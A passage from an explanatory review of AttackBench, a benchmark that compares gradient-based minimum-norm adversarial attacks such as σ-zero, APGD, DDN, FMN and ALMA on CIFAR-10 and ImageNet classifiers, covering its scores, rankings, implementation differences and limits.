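| Attack B | 1 | 2 | fails | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 100 |
| Attack C | fails | 2 | 4 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 40 |
| Best known | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 100 |

Here ε₀ is 4, because the best known perturbation for the third image has that size. Attack B gets a perfect score despite failing on a third of the images, while Attack C fails on the same number and gets 40. The hardest image determines ε₀, so no attack earns credit for it, and failing on an easy image lowers the score much more than failing on a hard one. With thousands of images, a single failure has little effect, but failures on easy images still count for more.

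An outlier can also compress the scores. If the best known perturbation for the third image were 20 instead of 4, and Attack A found it, A's score would rise from 88 to 98, even though its perturbations on the first two images would still be 20% too large.

Some published scores do not fit the definition. Under ℓ2, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and computed no gradients. The 5.2% of images counted as successes are ones the network misclassifies without any attack. The score should therefore be zero, but it is listed as 66.2.

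Something similar happened with FAB on Xiao and colleagues' network. The original code found adversarial examples for most images, though distant ones, and scored 1.4. The TorchAttacks version found almost none and scored 50. The code may record failures in some unexpected way. This should hardly affect the leading attacks, which succeed on nearly every image, but the scores of attacks that often fail are unreliable.

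### Which attacks came out ahead

The table gives the three highest-scoring attacks for each norm, with run times in seconds. The CIFAR-10 times generally match those for the slowest of the five networks.

| Norm | Dataset | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | CIFAR-10 | σ-zero, 98.4 (292 s) | FMN, 85.3 (279 s) | VFGA, 80.2 (106 s) |
| ℓ0 | ImageNet | σ-zero, 99.8 (345 s) | FMN, 87.5 (359 s) | VFGA, 71.2 (76 s) |
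| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | PDPGD, 93.2 (280 s) | APGD, 90.9 (892 s) | FMN, 90.4 (276 s) |
| ℓ1 | ImageNet | APGD, 98.0 (1,086 s) | PDPGD, 97.3 (339 s) | Targeted APGD, 94.8 (990 s) |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | DDN, 92.9 (278 s) | APGD, 92.9 (709 s) | Targeted APGD, 92.2 (642 s) |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | DDN, 98.6 (336 s) | Targeted APGD, 98.1 (325 s) | BIM, 97.3 (1,252 s) |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | Targeted APGD, 97.6 (626 s) | APGD, 97.5 (712 s) | BIM, 94.6 (692 s) |
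| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | Targeted APGD, 99.2 (359 s) | PDPGD, 98.2 (409 s) | FMN, 98.2 (335 s) |

VFGA is a sparse attack that stops as soon as it succeeds, and BIM is a forerunner of PGD. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments in total, but the counts they list for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

Only ℓ0 has a clear winner. In the other norms, the gap between first and third place is at most about three points, and in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 it is less than one. ALMA's best placing was fourth, with a score of 92.5 in ℓ1 on ImageNet. FMN was not in the top five there, although its median in the ALMA tests was much smaller than ALMA's. The score covers the whole curve, so it may reflect FMN's failures on harder images better than the median does.

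A few attacks have a low average on CIFAR-10 largely because of Xiao and colleagues' gradient-masking network. The next table shows the average of the scores for individual networks with and without that network, using the AdvLib versions throughout.

| Norm | Attack | All five networks | Without Xiao and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93 | 94 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 90 | 90 |
| ℓ1 | ALMA | 70 | 84 |
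| ℓ1 | FAB | 67 | 84 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 93 | 95 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 92 | 94 |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 91 | 93 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 82 | 82 |
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 76 | 86 |
| ℓ2 | FAB | 75 | 94 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 91 | 92 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 90 | 93 |
| ℓ∞ | FAB | 78 | 98 |

Without that network, FAB would be second in ℓ2 and third in ℓ∞, even though the pass limit allows it so few iterations. On that network, it scores 2 or lower. It also failed completely on another model by Xiao and colleagues in the AutoAttack study. FAB is thus strong on most models but nearly useless on some, and someone testing a new defence can't know in advance whether it will work on theirs.

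ALMA's results are uneven in a different way. In ℓ2 it had the highest score on Wang and colleagues' network, 98.4, but scored only 62.5 on Stutz and colleagues' network and 37.6 on Xiao and colleagues'. It succeeded on every image of all five networks, so its low scores on those two must come from adversarial examples that were much farther from the original images than necessary.

The primal-dual results match the theory behind the attacks. In ℓ2, where the norm is smooth, PDGD averaged 92 and PDPGD only 76. PDPGD, the proximal version, did better under ℓ1, the kind of non-smooth norm Matyasko and Chau designed it for.

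Carlini and Wagner's attack does better than its reputation for slowness suggests. With only 2,000 passes, it scored 96.0 on the undefended network and 94.4 on Wang and colleagues' network, each about two points behind DDN. On Zhang and colleagues' certified network, it scored only 58.2 against DDN's 88.7. DeepFool's best ℓ2 average was only about 41.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks set their step size independently of the gradient's size, as DDN did in 2018, and that every first-placed attack reduces its step size during the run. These are correlations, since neither feature was tested in a controlled way. BIM and PGD use a fixed step size and still came third and fourth in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

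### One attack, several implementations

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9 and ART's version about 26. ART runs five random restarts by default, whereas the original runs one. When both have the same limit on passes, ART's restarts use them up before the search can reach smaller perturbations.

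On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD did much better than the original, scoring 95.9 against 36.2 in ℓ2 and 97.0 against 39.1 in ℓ∞. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the ratio of logit differences. A user who picks APGD from a list of attacks would have no reason to expect a gap of about 60 points between implementations.

FMN's results also depend on the implementation. Its original, AdvLib and Foolbox versions performed almost identically in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 the scores for individual networks averaged 54 for Foolbox's version and 91 for AdvLib's. Foolbox's ℓ0 version crashed during the projection.

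DDN's first place in ℓ2 depends on whether it rounds images to 256 levels. AdvLib's entry comes in two forms, DDN and DDN-NQ, where NQ apparently stands for "no quantisation". DDN averages 92.9 on CIFAR-10 without rounding and 88.5 with it, and the lower score would put it behind both versions of APGD, PDGD and FMN.

Rounding may also explain the conflicting results for DDN on ImageNet. In the ALMA tests, DDN's median ℓ2 perturbation after 1,000 iterations was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for ALMA and 0.36 for FMN, but AttackBench ranks DDN first. Zhang and colleagues had shown that rounding can change such small perturbations considerably. The two studies also used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

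The Brendel–Bethge attack came last or close to last in three norms, mostly because it failed to start. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's ℓ2 version made 634 forward passes but no backward passes, so it took no gradient steps, evidently because it couldn't find a misclassified starting point. On Stutz and colleagues' network under ℓ∞, however, it succeeded on 92% of images and scored 90.7. Its low rank is therefore evidence of a problem with its default starting procedure, but only weak evidence against following the boundary.

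Other faults were programming errors. TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashed on certain labels, its FAB lacked a case for ℓ1, and the original Brendel–Bethge code crashed if any image in the batch lacked a misclassified starting point. The original FAB code and ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack also waste backward passes by computing the gradients of two logits separately and subtracting them, when one pass on the difference would be enough.

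### Fixed-budget attacks with a search

APGD, PGD and BIM need a perturbation size set in advance. To compare them with minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran each one at up to ten sizes per image and divided the 2,000 passes among the runs. They started at a size of 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. They halved the size after a success and doubled it after a failure until they had both a success and a failure, then continued by binary search.

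On the toy classifier, where the smallest adversarial perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2, the attack would succeed at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and fail at 0.125. Six more runs would narrow the range to between 0.1992 and 0.2012. That is precise enough, but each run gets only about 200 passes, or 100 iterations. If the attack fails at some size only because it ran out of iterations, the search wrongly rules out that size as too small.

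Despite this, targeted APGD led ℓ∞ on both datasets, and APGD led ℓ1 on ImageNet and almost tied with DDN in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. These results weaken the case for special minimum-norm methods, at least with 2,000 passes. The earlier ALMA tests had suggested that APGD needed far more computation. In ℓ2, targeted APGD with a binary search used about 10,700 passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 12,200 on ImageNet, reaching median norms of 0.38 and 0.34. ALMA reached 0.38 and 0.35 with 2,000 passes.

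The original APGD was also slow in AttackBench, taking two to three times as long as DDN or PDPGD. Most libraries can't give each image in a batch its own perturbation size, which makes the search inefficient. AdvLib can, and its version of targeted APGD averaged 96.8 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, less than a point below the original, and took at most 223 seconds, faster than FMN.

### Limits of the reference and the budget

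AttackBench has no true minimum for any image, so its reference is the best result from the implementations tested for the same norm. All of them use gradients and are limited to 2,000 passes. On CIFAR-10 there were 6 implementations for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞, and on ImageNet there were between 6 and 10 for each norm. If every attack misses a closer adversarial example, the score doesn't reflect it. Such misses are most likely on Xiao and colleagues' network, because attacks without gradients are known to work better there and the benchmark includes none.

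Scores can also fall when new attacks are added to the comparison. If a new attack found a perturbation of 0.8 for the first image in the worked example, Attack B's score would drop from 100 to 96 without any change in its results. A score is therefore meaningful only together with the set of attacks used to compute the reference.

The single limit of 2,000 passes favours attacks that finish within it. In the ALMA tests on MNIST, DDN's median ℓ2 perturbation after 100 iterations was 1.86 and ALMA's was 2.38, but both reached 1.61 after 1,000. DDN would therefore have ranked well ahead of ALMA under a limit of 200 passes, but level with it under 2,000. AttackBench's tables do not show how the rankings would change under a different limit. FAB and PDPGD, which improved greatly with restarts in their own papers, might do better with more passes.

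The team behind the benchmark had a stake in the results. Rony and Ben Ayed worked on DDN, ALMA and AdvLib; Cinà, Pintor and Biggio worked on σ-zero; and Pintor, Biggio and Roli worked on FMN. Default settings and public code limit the room for bias, and ALMA's mediocre ranking suggests that the team did not favour its own attacks. But Rony chose some of the defaults in AdvLib, the library that produced most of the leading minimum-norm results.

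### Comparisons since 2024

Cinà and colleagues promised a continuously updated leaderboard when the final version of their paper appeared in April 2025. Adding an attack is easy because AttackBench stores the best known distance for each image and doesn't need to rerun the earlier attacks. On the project page, Cinà, Rony and Pintor list the same 20 attacks and 102 implementations as in the paper, so the coverage does not appear to have grown.

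The newest networks in AttackBench date from 2023. One of its four ImageNet models comes from Debenedetti and colleagues' work on robust vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions. The published scores average all four models, so they do not show whether the ranking differs on transformers. In separate tests of σ-zero on a model by Debenedetti's group, the usual ℓ0 ranking held, with σ-zero ahead of the Brendel–Bethge attack and FMN.

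The 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues supports AttackBench's ℓ0 result, since σ-zero dominated again. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the results favoured APGDmin, which is newer than AttackBench. This fits AttackBench's findings, because APGDmin combines parts of APGD and FMN, which both did well there. However, Pintor and Biggio worked on both studies, so the 2026 study is not an independent check.
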